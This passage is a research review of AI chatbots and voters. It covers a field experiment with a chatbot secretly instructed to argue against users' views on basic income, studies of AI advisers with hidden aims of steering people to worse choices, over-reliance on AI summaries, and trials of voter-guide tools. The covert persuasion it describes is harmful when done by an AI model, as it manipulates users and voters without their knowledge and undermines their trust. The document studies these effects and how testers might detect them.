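Velez and colleagues built a chatbot platform that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5 and had the usual features, such as web search and voice. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants could bring over their preferences from the chatbot they already used. They spent four weeks getting used to the new one through tasks such as planning trips, and their trust in it rose slightly.

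In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. The experiment concerned universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to every person. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it fits naturally into conversations about work and money.

| Group | Participants | For eight weeks | In the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden persuasion | 1,422 | A chatbot that argued against their view when it saw an opening | A chat about autumn |
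| Open persuasion | 632 | An ordinary chatbot | One chat that argued against their view |
| Control | 1,106 | An ordinary chatbot | A chat about autumn |

The chatbot had a hidden instruction to raise the subject at most once in a conversation, briefly, and only where it fitted. Participants earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, on any topic. In the final survey, they answered three questions about a basic income before and after the chat.

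| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in standard deviations (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

(An effect in standard deviations is the size of the change divided by the normal spread of people's answers.)

The effect of the hidden persuasion is so small that it is hard to distinguish from zero. Its margin of error just touches zero, and seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect. The 1-point change in support could be anything from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. A company could not rely on such an effect, but even a 1-point gain would decide a very close referendum.

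### Why the hidden persuasion did so little

After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned a basic income to only a third of the hidden-persuasion group. The researchers then gave all three groups a daily economics story and suggestions for conversations about money, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the experiment. Other political subjects would have come up even less often. Immigration appeared in 0.3% of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04%.

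The people who never met the argument pull the average down. To estimate the effect on the others, the researchers divided the overall effect by the increase in the share of participants who had met the argument:

effect on those who met the argument = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The 51-percentage-point figure is lower than the 60% because it counts only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Some of its remarks against a basic income, for instance, began by conceding the benefits. The calculation also assumes that the hidden instruction affected people only through such conversations, which seems reasonable.

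Rarity explains only part of the gap. If it explained all of it, about half the group would have moved by 0.36 SD, and the average shift would have been 0.18 SD. The actual average was less than a fifth of that.

The brevity of the remarks is probably another cause, because a passing comment in an answer about household budgets can't contain many facts. In a typical conversation where the chatbot brought up a basic income, it wrote 54 words about the idea, compared with 212 in the open chat. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found, in the contest with the debaters, that AI lost its advantage over coached experts when it had to write at human speed and length.

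More remarks didn't produce a larger effect either. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings encountered the argument 1.9 times on average, compared with 0.8 times for those with the fewest, but the first group moved no further. Two brief remarks in eight weeks are very few, so this doesn't rule out an effect that builds up over months or years.

Timing probably matters too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but some of the hidden remarks were weeks old by the final survey. Among participants who had given the chatbot an opening within the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect of encountering the argument was 0.14 SD, double the figure for everyone. This comparison is only suggestive, because these participants talked about different things from the rest. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but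 dropped it because the first effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 0.36 SD lasted. In earlier experiments, between a third and two-fifths of the effect of a persuasive conversation remained after a month or so. At that rate, 0.12 to 0.14 SD would have been left, about twice the hidden argument's effect rather than five times.

### Whether users noticed

Users rated the covertly persuasive chatbot slightly worse than the ordinary one. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.12 points more biased and 0.13 points more inclined to persuade, and they were about 0.13 or 0.14 points less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

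Velez and colleagues conclude that a company using hidden persuasion would risk losing customers, but the evidence for that is fairly thin. Participants in the hidden-persuasion group sent about as many messages as the others and trusted the platform just as much. They were paid to use it, however, so their steady use doesn't prove that ordinary customers would stay. They had also learned at sign-up that they might encounter persuasive material, which may have made them more alert than most people.

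Participants rated the more forceful, open chat 1.28 SD more biased than the chat about autumn, while the hidden persuasion raised perceived bias by only 0.12 SD. A company that wanted a larger effect would therefore run a much higher risk of discovery, at least if it relied on arguments that users can read.

### Voters who ask for advice

Velez and colleagues infer that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracy. Their experiment supports this well for a chatbot that slips politics into unrelated conversations.

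The inference is much weaker for voters who ask for guidance. A voter who uploads a ballot has already raised politics, so the chatbot doesn't need to wait for a chance to mention a candidate. Its whole answer can be about the contest, so its argument doesn't have to fit into 54 words. Only about 0.7% of conversations on the platform concerned the midterms, but the experiment ended five weeks before the election, and Anthropic's records show that requests for voter guidance rise sharply on Election Day.

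A pilot on the same platform comes closer to this situation. In the third week, before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue that social media benefits mental health, while for the rest it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations.

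| Situation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hidden persuasion, whole group | 0.034 SD |
| Hidden persuasion, people who met the argument | 0.07 SD |
| Hidden persuasion, people told to discuss the subject | 0.17 SD |
| Open persuasion, measured immediately | 0.36 SD |

The pilot's effect was five times that of the main experiment. It faded to 0.03 SD within nine weeks, but such an effect could still influence a vote cast in the meantime. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the subjects differed and the pilot's instruction also steered the chatbot towards favourable sources when it searched the web.

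People who want advice may be easier still to steer when they have no opinion to defend. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to consult an AI adviser about choices such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these advisers raised the share of people who preferred a worse option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and up to 20 in emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called them helpful. The decisions had nothing to do with politics, and a Democrat would be harder to steer away from a presidential candidate than from a fitness tracker. But choosing a judge from four unfamiliar names is fairly similar to choosing among four unfamiliar products.

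Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, whose attitudes are the hardest to change. That is plausible for well-known politicians, but less so for judges and ballot measures, on which even an engaged voter may start without a view. These are also the contests in which Claude's users most often wanted help deciding how to vote.

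The choice of subject also limits what the main experiment can show. It should be easy to change people's minds about a basic income, and the researchers expect smaller effects on more polarised issues or in a prominent election. But an obscure ballot measure may be more like a basic income than like a presidential race.

The main experiment was also limited to steering the chatbot through its instructions. The researchers did not retrain it to be more persuasive, although retraining had increased the effect in earlier experiments, and they did not feed it skewed sources, as an outsider might. An answer based on skewed sources can favor a candidate without any obvious argument, for example by describing one candidate in detail and the other in a sentence.

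Independent testers could catch some of this, because any steering has to appear in the answers. After the Post told OpenAI how often ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief, the share fell from 22% to 4% in the next round of tests. An instruction like the one in the field experiment would be harder to find, because that chatbot argued for a basic income with its opponents and against it with its supporters. A tester would have to pose as both and talk to the chatbot about money for long enough that it had a chance to make its argument.

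## Over-reliance on AI summaries: what experiments and browsing data show

A chatbot can mislead voters without anyone intending it to, if voters accept wrong answers they could have checked. Experiments show that people often do this, and browsing records show that they seldom open the sources cited in an AI summary. Most of this evidence comes from health questions, shopping and trivia. Few researchers have tested voters reading AI summaries of parties or candidates, and the closest experiments used political headlines.

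### Telling reliance from over-reliance

A good summary should change the minds of people who had the facts wrong, so influence alone is not over-reliance. For example, a resident who switches to "yes" on a school loan because an AI summary gives the auditor's correct figure has not relied on the summary too much.

Researchers therefore look at what people do when the AI is wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI output, and warns that the opposite mistake, under-reliance, can do as much harm. In their simplest form, the two rates are:

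over-reliance = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers shown

under-reliance = right answers rejected / all right answers shown

In an experiment reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two leading answers to each question. They adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong (the over-reliance rate). The 16-point gap suggests that participants were only slightly able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

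Counting the errors people accept does not identify voters who mistake a correct but incomplete summary for the whole story. To help detect them, researchers can measure whether people open the sources and compare how much a summary changed their views with how much they think it did.

Some reliance is justified. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 news article summaries from three AI-powered browsers and found them broadly accurate. Summarizing a supplied article is probably easier than answering an open question about a candidate, a task on which Forum AI found far more errors.

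### Summaries that move opinions

The best-known experiment on search summaries measures how much they influence readers' attitudes, not how often readers accept their errors. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed four results describing benefits, four describing harms and four that were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms. The table shows how much further their answers leaned towards the summary's side than the answers of people who saw no summary.

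| | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | 0.25 SD | 0.27 SD |
| Intention to act, such as drinking raw milk | 0.09 SD | 0.21 SD |
| Support for a related policy | 0.04 SD | 0.23 SD |

(The 0.09 and 0.04 are too small to distinguish from zero.)

Attitudes shifted by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale. The shift was larger when the summary appeared at the top of the page than in the middle, though this was clear only for summaries of harms. Placement had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support.

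Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the issue, but summaries of harms had about the same effect regardless of familiarity. Participants who generally trusted AI moved further in most comparisons. If the pattern for unfamiliar issues holds in elections, summaries should matter most in votes on judges and ballot measures. But Xu and colleagues asked about familiarity only after people had seen the page, so the summary may have affected how familiar they said they were.

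Everything in the summaries was also in the 12 results. A reader who gave every result equal weight would have had no reason to shift, so the shift comes fairly close to over-reliance. The experiment isn't a clean test of over-reliance, because participants were only told to browse the page and could not open the results. The summaries were also deliberately one-sided, and nobody measured how long the effect lasted.

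### When the AI is wrong

To measure over-reliance directly, researchers give people wrong answers on purpose. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier tests of this kind on topics such as car buying, medical searches and quiz questions.

In *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026), 261 people searched the web to find out whether a medical treatment works, such as melatonin for jet lag. Some had an AI overview above their results, which gave the wrong answer whenever they searched for a direct answer. Of those with ordinary results alone, 65.9% reached the right conclusion, compared with 43.2% of those with the misleading overview, though both groups were equally confident.

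Across the whole experiment, people who opened at least one search result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who opened none. Careful people may be more likely both to open results and to get the answer right, so reading the pages may not explain the entire difference.

People can find an AI's errors harder to catch after it has given them correct answers. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, asked 917 people factual questions about online videos. Some had an AI assistant that answered correctly for two rounds and then, without warning, gave plausible wrong answers in the third. Among participants who had not watched the relevant part of the video, accuracy fell to about 20%, roughly 30 points below that of people without AI. Those who had watched it lost 5 to 9 points. Participants' confidence averaged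 about 4.5 out of 5 throughout.

The same experiment shows why people rely on AI. When the assistant was honest, it raised accuracy by 27 to 35 points among people who had skipped the video. A voter could easily get both correct and incorrect answers in one evening, and after several correct ones about registration deadlines, may trust a wrong one about a candidate.

AI also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the model nearly always got these wrong. Only bad advice could show whether people were deferring too readily, since following good advice is sensible.

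In the first two experiments, participants without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time, compared with 6% and 3% for those who could consult it. In another experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while the average confidence rating rose from about 30 to 76. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared without participants asking for it, as a search summary does.

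Leaving a contest blank on a ballot is like answering "I don't know." Some voters who would once have skipped the contest for judge may now vote in it because a chatbot has given them information. That is a gain if the information is good. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions on which the information was bad, so their experiments can't show how often voters would be worse off.

### Political headlines

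*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments on AI fact-checks of political news. The 705 American participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot and then rated their trust again. The two chatbots ran on GPT-5.1 and could search the web. The researchers gave one a left-leaning outlook and left-leaning news sources, and the other a right-leaning outlook and sources. In the first experiment everyone used both chatbots, and in the second each person chose one.

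| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When a headline was true, a wrong verdict from the chatbot shifted people's judgments about as much as a right one. People were more resistant when the chatbot called a false headline true. Whether they shared the chatbot's political leaning made surprisingly little difference.

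The chatbots did more good than harm, because they labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly. He and colleagues did not plant the errors, so the headlines that the chatbots got wrong may have differed from the rest, for instance by being more ambiguous.

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an older experiment in which participants saw headlines with fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 percentage points when ChatGPT had called them false. Belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when ChatGPT said it was unsure, so even a fact-check that openly states uncertainty can mislead. Fact-checks written by people did improve participants' ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

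The results from the different fields can be put roughly side by side:

| Subject | Fall in correct answers when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|
| Videos, relevant part not watched | 29–32 points |
| Medical treatments | 23 points |
| Details in films | 18 points |
| True political headlines | 13 points |
| Videos, relevant part watched | 5–9 points |

People may defer less on politics, where they already have opinions and some knowledge. But the headline figure comes from a much weaker chatbot than today's, and the tasks differed in many other ways, so the order of the rows is weak evidence.

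All these tests also used questions with known correct answers, so researchers could count how often people accepted an error. In voter guidance, they can do this only for factual claims, such as how a senator voted on a bill, because a voter's final choice has no correct answer to check it against. It is far harder to judge whether someone trusted a chatbot too much when it called a candidate "the better fit."

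### How rarely people open the sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary.

| What people did next | Page with AI summary | Page without |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
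| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

These figures alone don't prove that the summaries caused the difference, because Google shows summaries more often for questions and long searches. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalysed the data and found that the differences in ordinary clicks and ended sessions remained after accounting for the type of search and individual habits. The researchers had identified which searches produced a summary by rerunning them in April, so some users may have seen a different page in March.

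A field experiment gives firmer evidence that AI summaries cause people to click fewer ordinary results. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI summaries from Google's results and closed the gap so that nothing looked missing. On searches that would normally trigger a summary, people who could see it clicked an average of 0.38 ordinary results per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 clicked by those for whom it was hidden. The drop occurred mainly when the summary was at the top of the page.

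In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the summaries drew about 8% of all clicks. This is consistent with Pew's 1%, because Pew counted visits to the page, and most of those led to no click. For every 100 visits, Pew's figures give about eight clicks on ordinary results and one on a cited source, so the cited sources received about one click in nine.

Chatbot users visit other sites even less often. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) reports that, in desktop browsing records from October 2024 to July 2025, 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Much of this gap may be unrelated to trust, because people also use ChatGPT to draft letters or write code, and many of its answers involve no web search.

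Not clicking is only weak evidence of over-reliance, because someone who gets the election date from the summary has no need to go further. None of these studies separated political searches from the rest, so they don't show whether people check more carefully when choosing a candidate.

Links can also reassure people who never open them. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), 4,927 American adults rated Google's AI summaries. According to Møller and colleagues' summary of the result, links and citations increased trust even when they were wrong or invented. The absence of clicks is therefore more worrying than it would be if people gave unopened links no weight.

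### Influence that people don't notice

The clearest evidence that people underestimate a summary's influence comes from shopping, not politics. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 Americans judged a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags on Amazon, as if buying for a friend. They rated each product after reading its description, then again after reading an AI summary of customer reviews and after reading four actual reviews. The researchers varied the order of the summary and the reviews, and made each either positive or negative.

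At the end, participants ranked the sources by helpfulness. They placed the AI summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it had moved their ratings more than the reviews nearly twice as often, in about 27% to 28% of cases. They rarely made the opposite mistake, ranking the summary higher when the reviews had moved their ratings more in only about 5% of cases.

Wang and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and helpfulness is not quite the same as influence. A shopper might change a rating sharply after reading a negative summary but still find the reviews more helpful because they explained what was wrong with the camera.

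The evidence on reading order is stronger because the researchers assigned the order at random. An AI summary moved attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when people read it before the reviews, but by only about 0.4 when they read it afterwards. The reviews had a similar effect whether people read them first or second. When the two sources disagreed, people moved further towards the reviews, so reading the original material corrected the first impression. On a search page, however, the summary usually comes first and most people never open the results.

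### Remedies and their cost

One remedy is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's, which researchers call cognitive forcing. A voter might have to say where the candidates stand on housing, or say they don't know, before the summary appears. According to a review of earlier work in *AI Watchdog* (2026), this reduces over-reliance in one-off decisions more dependably than adding explanations. But three versions failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

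Explanations can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. In five studies with 731 participants, also reviewed in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. By that logic, a link to the exact sentence in a candidate's platform should help a voter more than a link to the whole document.

Bink and colleagues tried a more demanding approach, showing some participants the same misleading overview beside a chatbot that refused to give answers and instead asked questions about how to judge sources. In this group, 52.2% reached the right conclusion, compared with 43.2% of those who had only the overview, but the difference could be due to chance. The conversations lasted about three minutes on average, and fewer people went on to open a search result. Some said the chatbot had made them think. Others found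 it tedious, and one told it, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you". It would be hard to persuade voters to use such a tool when they have 61 candidates for governor to consider.

A gentler option is to show the evidence without a verdict. In the fact-checking experiments reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), this was the only form of assistance that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. A voter guide could likewise quote two candidates on rent control without saying which is closer to the voter's view. The voter would have more to read, and the choice of quotations could still favour one side.

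Another option, which *Beyond AI advice* (2026) recommends for accuracy, is to have the person and the AI judge separately and then combine their answers by a rule. This makes sense for a question such as whether a headline is true, but it suits voting much less well because the rule would take part of the choice away from the voter.

Paying people for accuracy also helped a little in the film experiments. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid ten cents for each correct answer and deducted ten for each wrong one, people consulted the AI less and were right more often. They still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. Voters have no such incentive, since one who gets a candidate's record wrong will probably never find out.

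Search engines could also move the summary below the results or leave it out, as Google's default search still did for election queries in June 2026. In the browser experiment by Agarwal and Sen, people without AI summaries rated their searches just as highly as people with them. This suggests that the change may inconvenience people less than one would expect from the complaints about the questioning chatbot. But voters would also lose correct summaries, and many would not read the sources anyway. Pew found that even on pages without an AI summary, people clicked a search result in only 15% of visits.

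## Trials of tools built to inform voters

Some researchers have tested whether good AI tools leave voters better informed. The experiments on over-reliance, by contrast, mostly gave people bad answers to see whether they would accept them. In the trials of good tools, AI helped people find facts during use, and did at least about as well as an official voter guide or a web search. There is much less evidence that these tools help people remember more afterwards or make them more likely to vote.

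### A chatbot against the official voter guide

California's official guide to the November 2024 election was 144 pages long, with four or five pages on each ballot measure. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher (2025) tested a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and took its answers from that guide. In October 2024 they recruited 1,463 California voters and assigned each one a measure on the minimum wage, rent control or penalties for theft and drug offences. Half used the chatbot and half used a digital copy of the guide.

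Participants answered five multiple-choice questions with their source open on the same page, and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. Two questions were basic, with answers in the first page or two of the guide. The other three, including one on the share of Californians who already live under local rent control, were in-depth and required further reading.

| | Voter guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
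| Basic questions answered correctly | 82.1% | 81.2% |
| In-depth questions answered correctly | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Confident wrong answers, in-depth questions | 24.8% | 11.2% |
| Time per in-depth question | 68 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Looked up another ballot measure afterwards | 6.8% | 11.6% |
| Correct answers a week later, without the source | 66.2% | 65.9% |

On in-depth questions, BallotBot improved accuracy by 18% and cut errors by more than half. On basic questions, it made no difference to accuracy and slowed people down by about five seconds, perhaps because glancing at a first page is quicker than typing a question.

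Ash and colleagues conclude from the fall in confident wrong answers that BallotBot made people better judges of their own performance. There is a simpler explanation. Wrong answers fell by 13.7 percentage points and confident wrong answers by 13.6, so people may have been just as sure of their remaining mistakes as before. (The comparison is rough. The guide group's 24.8% is slightly higher than its share of wrong answers, 24.3%, so the two rates must have different bases.)

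The quiz was also well suited to a chatbot. About 35% of the messages to BallotBot were quiz questions that participants had pasted in, and the researchers had worded the answers so that they were hard to find with a text search of the guide. The result therefore mainly shows that a chatbot is good at looking up answers to ready-made questions, while a voter at home has to think of the question first.

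Another task came closer to that situation. Before seeing either source, participants wrote down questions that would help them decide how to vote, and they could later look for the answers without being paid to. BallotBot users spent 80% longer on this, about 44 seconds instead of 25, but about 73% of both groups said they had found an answer. Ash and colleagues interpret the extra time as greater engagement, but the chatbot may instead have taken longer to give people what they wanted. The clicks on other ballot measures are better evidence of curiosity, though nearly nine in ten BallotBot users didn't look at another measure.

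The researchers asked participants how much they would have to be paid to answer one more question, as a measure of how much effort the task seemed to take. BallotBot did not change the average price. Among people who had known little about the measure and had just seen their quiz score, it lowered the price from 47 cents to about 41. People with little knowledge who had not seen their scores asked for about the same amount with or without BallotBot, so they may not have realised how much it had helped them.

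### What remained after a week

About a week later, 1,169 of the participants took another quiz without their source, and both groups got about 66% right. They also explained how they intended to vote. GPT-4 graded the quality of their reasons, and again there was no clear difference between the groups.

BallotBot left people with no more knowledge than the guide did, but its users may still have learned something, since nobody took the quiz before the experiment and every group had a source. Those who went back to BallotBot during the week scored 9 points higher on the quiz than those who didn't. Going back to the guide was associated with better reasons, by 0.8 points on a ten-point scale, rather than higher quiz scores. Because people chose whether to go back, those who did may have differed from the others to begin with, so these results don't establish that chatbots are better for facts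 and documents for arguments.

The researchers found no clear effect on how people voted or on turnout, which participants reported themselves after the election. BallotBot users were 1 percentage point more likely to vote "yes" on the minimum wage and 9 points more likely on both rent control and criminal penalties. With only 218 to 262 voters per measure, chance could explain all three differences. But the margin of error for criminal penalties runs from about −3 to +21 points, so the trial cannot rule out an effect large enough to decide most referendums.

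The participants were not typical Californians either. Of the full sample, 54% were Democrats, 17% were Republicans and 80% were highly educated. More than a third had dropped out by the final survey.

### A guide to the whole ballot

BallotBot covered one measure at a time. A team that included Robb Willer, a Stanford sociologist, and Ballotpedia's director of technology operations built an AI voter guide on Ballotpedia's data and tested it during the 2024 campaign with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, the team's own account, says users rated the guide as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. It also says that, compared with people who used their preferred source of election information, users of the guide reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party, and chose candidates who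 better fitted their policy views.

Comparison with a preferred source is a demanding test, because consulting one resembles what voters would otherwise do. But Stanford Impact Labs does not say how large any of these effects were. People's trust in a tool is weak evidence of its quality, since participants in other experiments were just as confident when the AI was wrong. Intention to vote is also weak evidence of turnout, since intending to vote is much easier than voting.

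The better fit between views and candidates is the most interesting result for voter guidance, but voters can reach it by changing either their candidate or their views. A voter who favours rent control but plans to vote for a candidate who opposes it could switch to a candidate who supports it or turn against rent control, and the fit would improve equally. Only the first change means that the guide helped the voter act on existing views.

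*A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports that a significant share of American adults in a national survey were open to using AI for voter information, although many worried about accuracy and bias. The team plans a trial with VoteMate, a nonprofit whose assistant answers questions about a voter's own ballot. The team also plans to compare this assistant with the leading general models on accuracy, neutrality and the kinds of election questions each will answer.

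### General chatbots against web search

AISI, the British government's AI security institute, tested ordinary chatbots instead of building its own. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues had 1,147 people in the UK rate 16 statements, half true and half false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model), and rated the statements again.

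Doing research made people believe the true statements more and the false ones less, and the effect was about the same whether they used chatbots or search. Chatbot users took 17.9 minutes on average and search users 19.8. Research also moved people's opinions in a progressive direction, again about equally with both methods. A study of political bias that tested only the chatbots might have attributed this shift to their leaning.

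The finding that chatbots and search helped people "about equally" is less precise than the paper's title suggests. On the scale of the statistical model, research improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.26, and chatbots and search differed by 0.02. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible, but the margin of error extended beyond that range, from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users could have gained anywhere from about a third less to half more than search users. The result makes a large disadvantage for chatbots unlikely but does not prove the two methods equivalent.

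In a second trial with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to persuade users or to support their existing beliefs. Neither instruction changed what people learned, which seems to conflict with the large effects in the persuasion experiments. But the persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, so its effects in the two directions could have cancelled out in the average.

Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, reached a similar result in two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, and about as much as people who used Google.

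These trials count in favour of general chatbots, but they covered prominent national issues on which much reliable text exists. Luettgau and colleagues did not ask about a school board candidate or a primary with 61 names on the ballot. They also used models without web search and tested participants only once, immediately after the participants had done their research.

### Two decades of voting advice applications

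VAAs have a much longer record, and early studies of them were very encouraging. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*, combined 22 studies with 73,673 participants in nine countries. They measured effects as odds ratios. The odds of voting are the number of people who vote divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio compares these odds for users and non-users:

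odds ratio = (odds of voting among users) / (odds of voting among non-users)

Across all the studies, the ratio was 1.87 for turnout and 1.44 for changing one's vote. In the experiments alone, the ratios were 1.24 and 1.04. The table converts these ratios into percentages, assuming that 70% of non-users vote and 20% of them change party.

| | Non-users (assumed) | Users, all studies | Users, experiments only |
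|---|---|---|---|
| Vote in the election | 70% | 81% | 74% |
| Change party | 20% | 26% | 21% |

The experiments show no clear effect on turnout, because their margins of error allow for turnout anywhere from 68% to 80%. Most of the apparent benefit came from studies that simply compared people who had used a voting advice application (VAA) with people who hadn't. People who seek out a questionnaire about party policies were probably going to vote anyway.

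In Switzerland, users of the voting advice application smartvote report a turnout 16.9 percentage points higher than non-users do. But *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?* (2021) found that introducing smartvote had no effect on turnout. It estimated the effects using the different times at which smartvote became available in different cantons. Voters did split their ballots more often to pick individual candidates, and no particular party seemed to gain.

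Evidence on knowledge is thinner, with only four studies in the meta-analysis. Three found that VAA users knew more about the parties' positions, while the fourth and largest found that they knew slightly less. *Do online voter guides empower citizens*, the only experiment among the four, studied over 1,000 Germans in 2017 and found a modest gain in knowledge but no clear effect on turnout or vote choice.

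### Why the early experiments may have missed something

The experiments had weaknesses too. Researchers usually encouraged one group to use a VAA and left the other alone, but people did not always comply. In a Swiss experiment, 83% of the encouraged group used one, as did 69% of the others. If using the VAA had changed the behaviour of 10% of its users, the two groups would have differed by only 1.4 percentage points.

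Most experiments also counted how many people switched parties. In *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*, Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues point out that good advice gives voters a reason to stay with their party if it comes out on top, and a reason to leave if the result surprises them. These effects can cancel out even if voters took the advice seriously.

Before the British election of July 2024, researchers sent half of 3,350 participants to WhoGetsMyVote, a voting advice application, and almost all of them completed it. The other half answered the same 25 policy questions but saw no result. The researchers recorded which party the application ranked first for each person, so they also knew what advice the second group would have received.

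Participants rated how close each party was to their own views on a scale from 0 to 10. Seeing the result raised the rating of the top match by 1.2 points immediately, by 0.6 after three days and by 0.4 after the election. The share who voted for their top match rose by 6.7 percentage points among people who had been undecided. Among all voters it rose by 1.6 points, too small a change to distinguish from zero. Turnout did not clearly change. When Germann and colleagues analysed the same data by counting switches, as earlier studies had, they found no effect, which supports their explanation of the earlier results.

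They also ran an experiment inside the public version of the website, with about 29,000 real users. The top match gained only half as much support there as in the paid survey. Paid participants probably read the results more carefully, and the same may be true in the AI trials.

The 6.7-point effect is a benefit only if the advice was good, and a different matching rule or set of questions would have given some people a different top match. A chatbot that moved undecided voters 6.7 points towards one party would cause alarm, but the VAA's influence is easier to defend because it depends on the voter's own answers and follows a rule that others can check.

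More than half of voters used a voting advice application (VAA) before recent elections in the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden, compared with about a fifth in Germany and a tenth in Canada. Users are usually educated and interested in politics, as Wurthmann, Hagemann and Marschall note in *Low education, high effects?* (2024), but in the British experiment the VAA had a stronger effect on the party preferences of younger and less educated voters.

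A chatbot might make the format easier for such people, and *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested one with 331 users before the 2024 European election in Germany. They mostly agreed that they understood politics better afterward. But people who already used chatbots every day were the most likely to report a large gain, so those less used to chatbots may benefit less. The study relied on users' own impressions and had no comparison group.

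### Why the results don't carry over to general chatbots

The most successful tools worked from fixed sources. BallotBot used the official guide, and the Ballotpedia-based guide used a database maintained by professional staff. *Polistemics* (2026), a test of how language models handle party positions, describes the data behind Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer as official, structured and produced jointly by citizens, parties and researchers. A general chatbot has to find its own sources on the web and may pick an obscure site with errors or a party's own newspaper.

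*Polistemics* also lists problems with the text a model receives: the relevant passage may be missing or vague, another passage may contradict it, or irrelevant material may surround it. BallotBot largely avoided these problems because each version covered one measure and a few pages of text. When the guide did not contain an answer, BallotBot could say so, and it gave no answer about 11% of the time. A general chatbot can nearly always give some answer, which is more satisfying for the voter but removes a useful warning that information is missing.

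Because of its narrow scope, BallotBot also avoided the hardest requests, such as forecasting a primary or choosing between two progressives. It only had to explain what a measure would do. California publishes an impartial analysis of every ballot measure, but no comparable analysis exists of how 61 candidates for governor would govern.

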